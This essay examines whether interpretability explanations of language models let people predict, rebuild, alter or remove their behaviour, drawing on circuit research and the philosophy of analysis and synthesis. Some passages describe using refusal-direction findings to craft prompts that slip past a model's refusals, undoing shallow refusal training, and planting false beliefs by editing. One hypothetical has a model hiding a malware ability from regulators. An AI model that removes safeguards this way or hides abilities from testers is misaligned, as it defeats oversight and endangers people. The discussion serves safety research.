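# Whether interpretability findings let people reproduce or change a model's behaviour, and the dual-use risk

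## What it means to understand, rebuild, change or remove a network's behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The field exists because nobody designs those parts. Engineers choose the overall architecture and the training procedure, and training then gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. A company can therefore build a language model that answers questions about law or chemistry without anyone there knowing how it reaches its answers.

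If researchers succeed in explaining how a network works, it does not obviously follow that anyone can do something new with it. Part of the confusion comes from the word "understanding". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. Under that definition, an explanation that gave nobody any new ability would not count as understanding, so the definition already settles whether understanding brings control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires only that interpretability characterise how a model computes its output. This less demanding definition is more useful because it leaves open whether understanding has practical benefits. The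 survey also notes that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer, and that hardly anyone has tested the assumption.

### The parts of a network and how researchers test them

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good language model continues with "Austin". It produces that answer using two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights are fixed by training and stay the same for every prompt. The activations are computed by the network for this particular prompt.

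Today's chatbots mostly use an architecture called the transformer, which works in layers. For each word, a layer takes a long list of activations and adds its own contribution to it:

new activations = old activations + output of attention + output of MLP

Attention moves information from one word to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each word and often retrieves stored facts. Layers add to the list rather than overwrite it, so researchers can ask what any single block contributed to "Austin".

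A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "Texas". It is often a direction in the space of activations. If h is the list of activations and φ is the Texas direction, φ·h measures how strongly Texas is present, and adding more of φ to h should push the output towards Texas-related content. Barez and colleagues treat this description as an approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

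Individual neurons would be easier to study than directions, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more at nearly right angles. A network can use those directions to represent features if few features are active at once.

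Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to unpack the crowd. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activations h as a very long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list with a decoder D. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term penalises a poor copy and the λ term penalises the use of many features. The copy is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report a case in which researchers put a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, so that the model ran on the rebuilt activations. It then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

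Features that feed into one another to carry out an identifiable computation form a circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced a circuit for the Dallas question in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin".

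A diagram like that is a hypothesis until someone interferes with the network. Ablation switches a part off: silence the Texas features and, if the diagram is right, the model should lose its grip on Austin. Activation patching swaps activations between runs. A researcher runs the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, copies the activations of one part from that run into the Dallas run, and watches how far the answer moves towards Sacramento. The importance of the part is

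M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score of the answer, for example how strongly the model prefers Austin to Sacramento.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers replace all activations outside it with those from a corrupted run. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

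### Predicting, reproducing, altering and removing

Someone with a carefully checked account of the Dallas circuit might use it to predict what the model will do on an untried prompt. For example, there is also a Dallas in Oregon, and a person who knows that the model identifies the state before the capital can predict that it will answer Salem if the Oregon features are stronger and Austin if the Texas features are. Sharkey and colleagues hope for much bigger predictions, up to the claim that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, which no finite set of behavioural tests could establish.

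Reproducing the behaviour in another system requires more, though some explanations look sufficient for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the induction head, a small circuit that completes repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Aunt" again, the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. A programmer could write that in a few lines from the description alone. The explanation of the Dallas circuit is not sufficient, because it locates the step from city to state to capital but leaves the other forty-nine capitals, and whatever lets the model parse the question, in the weights. A test of sufficiency still runs the circuit inside the original network, on the original weights, so it does not rebuild the behaviour, though it can easily be mistaken for reproduction.

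The explanation a builder relies on may also be wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, the algebra that describes things like rotations and permutations. Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts had gaps. Tiny networks trained on clean mathematical tasks are about the most favourable case for finding a correct explanation.

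Altering a behaviour means making the same model do something different. Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Model editing changes selected weights so that, for example, the model would from then on name Houston as the capital of Texas, however the question is phrased, while still naming Salem for Oregon. Barez and colleagues argue that finding where a fact is stored does not guarantee that it will be easy to change, even when researchers have confirmed the mechanism by intervening on it. One reason is that other parts of a network can take over when someone disables the part normally responsible for a behaviour, which researchers call the hydra effect.

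Removal is a stricter standard still. Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, and now also covers attempts to make a model lose a body of knowledge or an ability while keeping the rest. These attempts are hard to verify because a model that has lost a fact can give the same outputs as one that merely declines to state it. A common check is to train the model a little further and see whether the fact comes back too quickly for it to have been lost. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) mostly makes shallow changes. If so, training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place and may be easy to undo. The target of removal therefore matters a good deal, because a developer may want to remove knowledge of bioweapons while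 someone else may want to remove the model's refusal to share it.

### The comparison with a person who lacks the explanation

Each of these tasks has a version that requires no knowledge of the internals. A person can change the Dallas answer by putting "assume that the capital of Texas is Houston" before the question, or by fine-tuning the model on examples with the wrong capital. They can reproduce the behaviour by training a second model on the first one's answers, and predict what the model will do by trying similar prompts. So when a researcher with a circuit diagram changes a model's behaviour, that alone shows little about whether the diagram helped. The fifth task is to do it better than a competent person could without the diagram, and most claims about the power or danger of interpretability depend on it.

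Methods that use no knowledge of a model's internals are hard to beat. Barez and colleagues concede that prompting often outperforms methods that act directly on the internals, though their survey is sympathetic to those methods. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who gave AI agents tools for reading another model's activations and asked them to predict its behaviour in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts. On removal, the survey describes work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of the training text of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtering required no theory of the models' internals, but it did require control of training from the start,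 which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that interpretability-based methods were not outperforming methods that ignore a model's internals. They also relay a complaint that researchers have often left out this comparison and graded interpretability tools "on their own curve". They think an interpretability method can be worth having without outperforming the alternatives, since one that performs about as well now may do better later.

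A fair comparison would give two people the same model, access, time and computing power, but give only one of them the explanation. It would record whether each person succeeded, how much time and computing they used, and how much they damaged the model's other abilities, since an explanation might improve either of the last two without raising the success rate. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who searched for prompts that keep a model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal. This may be quicker than searching against the whole model, which would be a real advantage even if the slower search would also have succeeded.

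Ablation, steering and editing require access to a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders normally cannot get those of a closed one. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, so those best placed to use an explanation of its behaviour also have the strongest means of changing that behaviour without one.

Another difficulty is that the baseline changes over time. The refusal direction that Lin and colleagues exploited was itself an interpretability finding, and once somebody turns such a finding into a script, a person can run it without knowing why it works. That person counts as uninformed if the question is whether a new explanation helps an attacker today, but not if the question is whether interpretability research has helped attackers over the years.

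### Two senses of dual use

Research is dual-use when the same result can serve good and bad ends. In discussions of interpretability the term covers two different worries.

Misuse risk is the risk that a finding helps someone use a model to cause harm. Barez and colleagues give the example of a published analysis of the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An attacker with access to the model could use the analysis to write requests that do not activate the circuit. Editing methods that correct a model's false belief can insert one just as easily, and more precise edits are harder to notice.

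Capability spillover occurs when a finding made for understanding or safety helps others build more capable models. Sharkey and colleagues list ways this could happen: skipping computations that do not affect the answer, choosing better training data, and compressing a large model into a small one. They present these as benefits, and for most users they would be. They would be harmful only if AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe.

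The impact statement of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) says that the paper's method needs access to the weights, so it enables no new attacks on closed models, and that it does not improve what models can generate. It adds that someone could in principle use interpretability findings to cut safety-relevant circuits out of an open-weight model, but that simpler weight edits and fine-tuning already account for most of that threat.

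That last remark addresses misuse but not spillover. Misuse involves an attacker with a particular model and a particular aim. An experiment can measure how much further the attacker gets with the explanation than with the best method that does without it, which is the comparison just described. Spillover involves an AI company with a large budget and ordinary commercial aims. To assess it, one has to trace an improvement in a model back to an interpretability finding and then ask whether the company would have found it anyway, perhaps a few months later. An experiment can't answer that, because it would have to rerun the industry's history. The same finding can also matter much more for one risk than for the other. For example, a trick for faster inference may be useless to an attacker but valuable to every developer.

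### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can show whether being able to explain something implies being able to build it, but not how large the gap between the two is for a particular language model. Mathematical proof is more exact. It can establish that an explanation fits many different networks, or that it fits only one, provided the theorem's assumptions hold for the network in question.

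Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause, because researchers can run the same model with and without an intervention. But researchers choose the models and tasks, and small models and short answers are over-represented. Observing openly released models shows what people outside the laboratory do with the weights, but usually without a control group. A case report can prove that spillover happened at least once, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens, because hardly anyone writes up interpretability findings that improved nothing.

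Researchers rely on judgement where nobody has measured anything, and that includes most of the argument over what to publish. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 review, lists among the field's risks that its tools could be used to remove safety mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, from the same month, takes a more reassuring view. Both can be right, since a tool can be capable of harm and still be less effective than what attackers already have. But both are brief, passing remarks by people who work in the field, and neither should be treated as a finding.

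## Philosophical arguments about analysis and synthesis

Long before neural networks existed, people argued about whether explaining a thing enables anyone to make it. The argument starts in Greek geometry, where analysis and synthesis were two halves of one method. Pappus of Alexandria described the method in his *Mathematical Collection*, and MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry* gives the passage in English. In analysis, a geometer assumes that the problem is solved and works backwards to something known. Synthesis then reverses those steps to arrive at the construction.

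To draw an equilateral triangle on a line AB, a geometer first imagines the finished triangle, with its third corner at C. AC and BC are both as long as AB, so C must lie on the circle around A that passes through B and on the circle around B that passes through A. The geometer can draw both circles with a compass, so the analysis stops there. The synthesis is to draw them, mark a point where they cross and join it to A and B. If every explanation worked like this one, anyone who could explain a behaviour could also rebuild it.

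Many chains of reasoning don't reverse, though. If x = 3, then x² = 9, but if x² = 9, x could also be −3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* describes two ways of defending Pappus. Hintikka and Remes argued in 1974 that his geometer looks only for things that go together with the desired result, and that these need not follow from it logically. Other readers accept that the geometer derives consequences, and say synthesis is necessary because it shows whether the steps reverse. The geometer also has to introduce things the problem doesn't mention, such as the circles used to construct a triangle.

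Early modern scientists adopted the paired methods of analysis and synthesis. Isaac Newton split white light into colours with a prism and then recombined them into white light, so the synthesis confirmed the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Early Modern Conceptions of Analysis* describes Leibniz's and Kant's opposing views of what analysis could achieve. Leibniz proved that 4 = 2 + 2 by replacing each number with its definition (4 is 3 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, and so on). Each step replaces a term with its equal, so the proof works in either direction. Kant thought that most of mathematics needed more than analysis. In his view, analysing the concept of a triangle cannot show that its angles add up to two right angles, because the geometer has to draw a triangle and add further lines to it.

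Explanations of neural networks can resemble either case. A complete list of a network's operations is reversible in Leibniz's sense, since anyone can run it. A diagram of the dozen most important parts is closer to Kant's triangle, and anyone rebuilding the network from it would have to supply much that it omits.

Descartes valued analysis above synthesis because analysis shows how someone discovered a result, and he accused the ancient geometers of keeping their analyses secret. The accusation was probably unfair, because readers who work through Euclid practise analysis anyway. But it rests on the reasonable idea that a published method can give readers more new ability than a published result.

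### Knowing a thing by making it

In 1710 Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, claimed that people know a thing insofar as they make it. In *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, Esposito traces this idea from Hippocrates through Francis Bacon to the physicist Richard Feynman. When Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard read "What I cannot create, I do not understand".

Vico held that the true and the made are convertible, meaning that whoever makes a thing understands it and whoever understands a thing can make it. Feynman's sentence, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," makes only the second claim. Read literally, it is too strong, since astronomers understand eclipses but cannot create one. Feynman had also written on the board that one should know how to solve every problem that has been solved, so by "create" he probably meant working out a result for oneself.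 On that reading, a researcher who understood how a model finds state capitals should be able to write a procedure that finds them the same way, but would not have to be able to build a language model.

Synthetic biology offers clear counterexamples to the claim that makers understand what they make. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome. The institute's scientists had copied most of the genome from a natural bacterium and added a version of Feynman's sentence as a coded watermark. In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome* (2016), Hutchison and colleagues cut the synthetic genome down to 473 genes. The resulting cell was alive, but they did not know what 149 of those genes did.

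Neural networks are an even plainer counterexample. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that engineers grow them rather than build them. A defender of Vico could answer that the engineers made only the training procedure, which they do understand, and that training produced the rest. This answer preserves the principle, but the defender must then accept that a company can produce a working model without the knowledge Vico thought making would bring.

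The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued in *Vehicles* (1984) that it is easier to build a machine than to work out its mechanism from its behaviour. He described a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each back wheel. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, so that more light makes that wheel turn faster, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp, accelerates and hits it. An observer might call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, and might suspect elaborate machinery inside, although the inventor only had to connect two wires.

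Braitenberg called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. The inventor only has to follow the consequences of a design, whereas the observer has to search through all the designs that could produce the same motion. He added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

His observer sees only the outside of the cart, but interpretability researchers can inspect a model's internals, so the law doesn't show that their task is hopeless. It does count against the idea that builders need an explanation, because they can train a second model on the first one's answers without knowing how the first one works.

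### The argument in five premises

The step from "we have a correct mechanistic explanation" to "we can build or change the thing" needs more premises than it seems to:

1. Researchers have a correct mechanistic explanation of a behaviour.
2. A correct mechanistic explanation identifies parts such that altering them would alter the behaviour.
3. A person with the explanation can alter those parts while leaving the rest of the system intact.
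4. The explanation contains enough detail to specify a working replacement.
5. A person with that specification has the skill and the means to carry it out.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the person can change the behaviour, and premises 1, 4 and 5 imply that they can rebuild it. Either conclusion can hold without the other. A mechanic may be able to disable an engine that they could never manufacture, and an engineer may be able to design an equivalent of an engine that they can't alter because it is sealed in a satellite.

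### Whether taking a system apart yields a correct explanation

The first premise may be the hardest to satisfy. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined cell biologists studying a transistor radio by their usual methods. They buy many identical radios, sort the components by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. Somebody finds a wire whose removal silences the radio and gives it a name that suggests importance, though it only connects the aerial. By comparing a dead radio with a working one, these biologists could find a burnt-out component and replace it. They would not know how to fix a radio in which several components had drifted out of tune, because the parts and their connections would look the same as before.

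An engineer can repair the mistuned radio because engineers share a notation for drawing diagrams that include quantities. Lazebnik concluded that biology needed a similarly formal language. He judged understanding by the ability to fix a system, and later work has turned this test into a formal definition. The essay is a thought experiment without data, but the fault it describes is realistic. Removing parts one by one reveals which parts matter but can miss how precisely they have to be set.

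Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something similar on a real design in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers had designed the chip, so Jonas and Kording knew what the right explanation looked like. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience: disabling transistors one at a time, checking which ones responded to the brightness of the picture, and searching the recordings for statistical patterns.

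Disabling certain transistors stopped one game from starting but left the other two running. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that any program might use, though a careless analyst could have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong. The methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and could interfere with any transistor, so missing data cannot explain why the methods failed. A defender of the methods could reply that three games are a small sample of behaviour, and that a chip with little redundancy is unlike a brain. The experiment also shows that crudely disabling a behaviour doesn't require a correct explanation. A saboteur who only wanted to stop Donkey Kong could have removed the "Donkey Kong transistor" while being wrong about what it did. With a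 correct explanation, the saboteur could also have predicted which other programs might break.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks in much the same terms. Researchers know every weight exactly and can intervene anywhere, yet it is not obvious how to turn this into an understanding that lets them predict and control the network. Similarly, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare interpretability with neuroscience, note that a full map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour.

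Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, asks whether anyone could take a brain apart and put it together again. He describes the standard recipe as follows. Choose a mental capacity, split it into simpler functions, identify anatomical parts, match the functions to the parts, and then build a model and check that it reproduces the capacity. The recipe assumes that one can write the system S as

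S = S₁ ⊗ S₂ ⊗ … ⊗ Sₘ

where S₁ to Sₘ are the parts and ⊗ stands for the interactions that the analyst broke in order to isolate them. Synthesis reverses analysis only if each part behaves in isolation as it did inside the whole. That is roughly true of systems that Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, in which the interactions within a part are strong and those between parts are weak.

Two large projects, Blue Brain and SyNAPSE, relied on the idea that the cortex consists of repeated columns that all perform similar computations. Schierwagen cites evidence that the columns are not uniform, that some species lack them, and that nobody has found the basic function the columns supposedly compute. A part may serve several functions or share one with many other parts. He also points out that many internal organisations can produce the same behaviour, so researchers cannot infer the organisation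 from the behaviour alone.

Schierwagen then draws a much stronger conclusion from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that some systems have no complete computable model and that taking them apart destroys what made them work. Schierwagen says the brain is one of these systems, so reverse engineering it must fail. The evidence about columns does not support this conclusion, because it shows only that two projects chose the wrong building block, and a critic could respond by looking for better ones. Schierwagen treats that response as a refusal to face the problem, but his case against it depends on the brain being in Rosen's class, which he mostly asserts.

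Rosen's argument fails for artificial networks because a trained network is a computer program. A complete computable model of it therefore exists, and anyone with the weights can copy it exactly. The worry about near-decomposability still applies, because superposition and the hydra effect both give reason to doubt that a part will behave the same way in isolation as it does in the whole network.

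### From explanation to control

The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known argument that explanation and control belong together. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he held, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so the storm's explanation is the air pressure, not the barometer. On this view, a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different.

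On this view the second premise is close to true by definition, because a causal explanation must identify something that would make a difference if it were changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) relies on Woodward and the philosopher Carl Craver when it calls support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations. But Woodward did not require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. The moon explains the tides, for example, even though no one can move it.

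Craver extended the idea from causes to parts in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Under his criterion of mutual manipulability, a component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the component. Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory, and giving a person a memory task changes activity in the hippocampus. Stopping the heart also impairs memory, but a memory task leaves the heart much as it was, so the heart is only a background condition. In the Dallas example, the Texas features meet the criterion if silencing them weakens the answer "Austin" and asking the question activates them.

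Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can change a whole behaviour without also changing some of its parts, so half of Craver's test never uses a clean intervention in Woodward's sense. This is a serious problem for Craver's account of what makes something a part, but less so for the link with control, which depends on the other half of the test, changing a part and observing the behaviour.

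Analysis and synthesis are more closely linked in interpretability than in most sciences, because researchers confirm their explanations by intervening on the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. And researchers must be able to make the model misrepresent an input as having the property by inserting activations from another input. A researcher who has shown all this for "Texas" has already caused the model to make a mistake about Texas, so the experiments that confirm the explanation also show a way to control the model.

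Williams and colleagues describe a dispute about the same distinction. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that they could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that information in the activations is not a belief unless it drives what the model does. Marks and Tegmark (2024) then tested whether changing those activations changed the model's answers. Azaria and Mitchell's result lets someone monitor the model, but only a result from intervening on the activations offers a way to change it.

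The third premise also requires that the rest of the system stay intact, and philosophical arguments give little assurance that it will. A part can satisfy Woodward's definition and Craver's criterion for one behaviour while also contributing to many others that nobody tested, as the transistors in the 6502 did. People who hold the weights of an open-weight model can already access every part, so for such a model the premise depends mostly on side effects, which experiments have to measure.

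### From explanation to a working copy

Rebuilding raises different problems, and the oldest is multiple realisation, which means that quite different mechanisms can do the same job. He and colleagues illustrate it with a cash register, which could add up prices in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, using gears or silicon for any of these.

Philosophers usually cite multiple realisation to show that a high-level explanation is independent of the physical details. This independence helps someone who wants to rebuild a behaviour, because knowing that a register adds decimal numbers and carries the tens is enough to make another one from whatever parts are available. Researchers have written small network circuits by hand from descriptions like this. But someone who wants to alter the original register can't tell from the same description which gear to move. Multiple realisation also weakens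 the blackboard test, because a person who builds a register that uses Roman numerals can get every total right and may still be wrong about how the original worked.

Missing detail is a harder obstacle. An explanation is useful to people partly because it leaves things out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, meaning a description that is shorter than the data but lets one reproduce the data or predict more of it. They also quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model but far too imprecise to guarantee its behaviour or rebuild it.

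This creates a tension in the argument from explanation to rebuilding, because adding detail to an explanation makes it a better blueprint but a worse explanation. The full list of weights lets anyone reproduce the model exactly, but it explains almost nothing to a human reader. Nobody could build anything from "it works out the state first", although it is easy to grasp. A short description of the induction head, however, is enough both to understand it and to build one. Whether many behaviours in large models are like that is an open question, and it matters more to this argument than any general thesis about knowledge and making.

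Building something can also take practical skill that an explanation doesn't supply. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded from published information alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Aristotle's comparison of geometry with practical decisions suggests why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person deciding how to act works back from the goal to something they already know how to do. An explanation can therefore be usable by one reader but not by another who lacks the necessary skill.

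This obstacle is smaller in software, because much of what a skilled interpretability researcher does ends up as a script that other people can run, while an experimenter's feel for a laser is hard to write down.

### Two accounts written for interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard for an explanation of a network. It must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace an unbroken chain of causes and be open to refutation. They separate two ways in which an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well, so that for inputs from some set D

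sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where sᵢ are the activations that the explanation predicts and xᵢ are the ones the model actually computes. They want explanations detailed enough to turn into a program that runs.

If researchers had an explanation like that, premise 4 would hold without further argument, because running the explanation would reproduce the behaviour. But it would hold only for inputs in D and only for the model itself, and people mostly deal with larger systems that add search tools, repeated attempts or several models working together. The definition is a target, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that researchers have reached it for any large model. They say the whole project depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, for which they offer no argument. In its weaker form, the conjecture is that people can understand most of what matters in such a network's behaviour.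 If it is false, some networks rely on concepts that humans cannot grasp, and a program could then reproduce a behaviour accurately without anyone understanding the program.

They also argue that each model contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers are trying to extract. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one of these as the real level, and Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should do the same. They would judge a division of the network by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs, understanding how the model handles new cases, or detecting deception.

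Feature splitting is one piece of evidence in this dispute. A sparse autoencoder divides the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on settings the experimenter chooses. Someone who believes in a single correct division will see this as a defect of the tool, while Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct division to find. The evidence fits both views. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation to give someone depends on what that person wants to do with it.

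The disagreement affects how one thinks about misuse. If a single explanation served every purpose equally well, whatever helped a safety team monitor a model would also help an attacker alter it. If different purposes call for different explanations, researchers could publish one that is good for detection but of little use for sabotage. The second view seems more plausible, because a person needs to know much more to rebuild a behaviour than to notice it. But it offers limited reassurance about features that researchers have tested by intervention, because those tests also provide a working method of changing the model.

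Even a perfect explanation of a model would not settle what anyone should change. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that make a model withhold information. With the first, the model hides its ability to write malware when regulators are testing it. With the second, it withholds the home addresses of public figures. With the third, it declines to diagnose a person with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A researcher could describe all three as concealment, but Williams and colleagues would remove only the first. Someone who wanted to stalk a politician would start by removing the second, and could use the same explanation to find it.

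## Mathematical results on what an explanation determines

Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether a person could fix the system. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) makes that test exact. Under its definition, someone has reverse-engineered a circuit only if they can work out, with limited memory, the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a desired way. Requiring the smallest set rules out replacing the whole circuit, and the memory limit rules out trying every possible change in advance and storing the results in a table.

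Their circuit is a network of nodes, each of which repeatedly computes a function of its own stored value, its neighbours' values and any new input. One intervention changes the function at one node at one moment, so it resembles activation patching more than a permanent edit of the weights. The researcher sees the circuit's full specification and must write a program of at most M bits. Someone then gives the program a goal, which is a set F of acceptable behaviours, and the program has to find a set of interventions Z that solves

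minimise |Z| subject to f_Z ∈ F and |Z| ≤ L

where f_Z is the circuit's behaviour after the interventions and L is the largest number allowed. If there is no such set, the program must report that. It may try out up to Q sets of interventions before it answers.

A hypothetical example from neuroscience shows how much detail this requires. Suppose a brain region contains a "hotspot" that strengthens a reward signal and a "coldspot" that weakens it, and the region sends signals to two other areas. Both areas might receive the difference between hotspot and coldspot, or one might receive the ratio. A diagram with plus and minus signs on its arrows would look the same in both cases. But a surgeon who wanted to reduce both signals by the same fraction might need one intervention if both are differences and two if one is a ratio.

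### The undecidability result

Gurushankar and Grover proved that no algorithm can find, for every circuit, the smallest set of interventions that produces a desired behaviour. That set is empty exactly when the circuit already behaves as desired, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any given circuit has the behaviour. Circuits of this kind can simulate any computer program, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide such questions for all programs.

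The result holds for any L, even with unlimited memory. It assumes that the goal is non-trivial (some behaviours meet it and others don't), that each node's function is computable, that the program cannot try out interventions (Q = 0), and that nodes can store infinitely many values. The last assumption matters most here because with finitely many values the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always eventually reaches the right answer. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the theorem does not apply directly to a network of fixed size running on real hardware.

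In some simple systems the task is easy. Gurushankar and Grover describe a square grid of N × N nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal. Making it come out at the node in row i and column j requires altering |i − j| nodes on a path from the diagonal, and the program needs only enough memory to store two coordinates. They also solve the task for the network that computes the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of splitting a signal into frequencies. There the goal is to change a chosen group of outputs and no others. A single intervention can do this only if the group's size is a power of two, and the regular wiring shows which node to try. Unlike a trained network, both systems are regular by design.

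### Several explanations of one small network

The definition takes for granted that the researcher knows what every node computes. Interpretability researchers usually have to infer an algorithm from tests, and more than one algorithm may pass them. A network small enough to check by hand shows how. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

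h₃ = max(0, a − b)

h₄ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network answers 1 if y is greater than ½.

| a | b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two researchers can find different circuits that are each sufficient for the behaviour. One removes h₃ and h₄, finds that the network still gets every answer right with h₁ and h₂, and concludes that it checks for "at least one, but not both". The other removes h₁ and h₂, finds that the network also gets every answer right with h₃ and h₄, and concludes that it checks for "a without b, or b without a".

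To make the network answer 1 when both inputs are on, someone using the "but not both" explanation would silence h₂. This works, because y becomes 2 for that input and the other answers stay the same. To make the network answer 0 when only a is on, someone using the "a without b" explanation would silence h₃, but y only falls from 2 to 1, so the network still answers 1. Removing XOR altogether requires finding both circuits. Both explanations would fail the standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, since each accounts for only two of the four activations.

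In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's behaviour are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the field's own tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. In that network they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

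They then searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms passed an intervention test, with 159 perfect placements between them. These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Still, the network's behaviour clearly doesn't single out one algorithm.

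As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but there was no further significant drop beyond four gates. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate.

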